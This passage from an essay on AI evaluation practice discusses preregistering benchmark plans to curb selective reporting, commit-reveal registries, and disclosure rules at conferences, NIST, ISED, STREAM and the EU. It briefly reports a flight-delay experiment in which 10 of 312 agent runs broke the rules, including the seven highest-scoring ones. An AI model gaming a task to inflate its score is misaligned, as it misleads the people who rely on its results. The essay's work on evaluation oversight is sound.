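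Preregistration still relies on honesty, because anyone can test an existing model in private, find a configuration that works and then register it as a new plan. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest registering the whole procedure along with a rule for which future models qualify, then running it on the first qualifying model to come out. Nobody outside the developer can have tuned the procedure on that model, because they had no access to it when the plan was registered.

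The researchers tested the idea on two questions to which they knew the answers. In the first, models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020, before the public had chatbots, were written by AI. In the second, models compared food diaries from two ordinary days, when the second day was no more likely than the first to be lower in calories. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models and looked for false effects of at least 3 percentage points. A configuration that produced a false effect on one model did not do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second.

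The diary test used only 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would cross the threshold about 31% of the time, so many of the false effects may have come from luck rather than a misleading prompt. The protocol is useful in either case, since a lucky result also tends to disappear in a new test. But more than a quarter of the false effects persisted in the new test.

This approach would suit outside evaluators. The FixBench team could register its harness, settings and number of runs before Model M's successor came out, then publish whatever score it got. Registration would not restrain the developer, who can test the model for months before anyone else has access.

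| When the team registers | What it can still hide |
|---|---|
| After the run | Any run it decides not to register |
| Before the run, with an existing model | Private runs it made before registering |
| Before the model's release | Tests on earlier models and, for a developer, tests on the unreleased model |

A platform with a private test could partly prevent selective reporting by registering every submission as it arrives. Developers could still practise on similar tasks, but they could not hide failed attempts at the official ones.

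Evaluators who want to keep a plan secret until the test is over can publish its digest first and the plan later. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims* is a funding proposal for a tool to do this. The registry would also have to list digests whose plans have not been revealed. Otherwise, a team could register 20 plans and reveal only the one that worked.

Few evaluators preregister now. According to the same proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a format for reporting evaluations and found its preregistration field filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. The proposal's author is raising money to solve this problem, and so has a reason to stress it, but other sources also suggest that preregistration is rare.

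### What evaluators have to disclose

Research venues ask for much less than a full run record. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences do not require preregistration, and Mo writes that no major journal requires authors to submit the traces of their agents' work. The 2025 NeurIPS checklist asked authors whether their project had used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed ones. Readers could learn from an honest answer that unpublished runs exist, but not what those runs showed. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that ICML add a drift-audit artifact to its requirements.

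Government guidance is more detailed but mostly voluntary. NIST's January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks includes a section on analysing and reporting results. ISED asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the score, and any conflicts of interest. Its default is to disclose as much as possible, but it recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer.

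*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, requires a model report, at minimum, to describe what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. For full credit, the report must also say whether the developer registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

The EU's code of practice asks for reproducible evaluations, and also commits companies that sign it to giving the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples can show a regulator what a typical trial looks like, but they will usually miss rare problems. In the second stage of the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Five runs picked at random would include none of those ten about 85%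 of the time. A regulator should therefore also ask for the highest-scoring trials, or for the full set.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Kirgis and colleagues expect developers and benchmark creators to object to publishing logs because of contamination, trade secrets and privacy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for not showing users the model's raw reasoning, which is part of the transcript.

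ISED also raises a safety objection. Some tests contain detailed questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, and people could learn how to get around a model's safeguards from the log of a successful attempt. ISED recommends that evaluators withhold this material from the public and instead describe how they built and checked the dataset.

These are good reasons to restrict some files, but weaker reasons to refuse all outside checks. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing personal details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can re-score a run without publishing the tasks or the developer's prompts. This protects trade secrets less well if the auditor also works for a competitor, which is another reason for a neutral body to choose the auditor.

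Developers could also publish how many runs they made, the score of each run and how many trials failed. These figures contain no tasks, prompts or personal data, so none of the objections is a strong reason to keep them secret.
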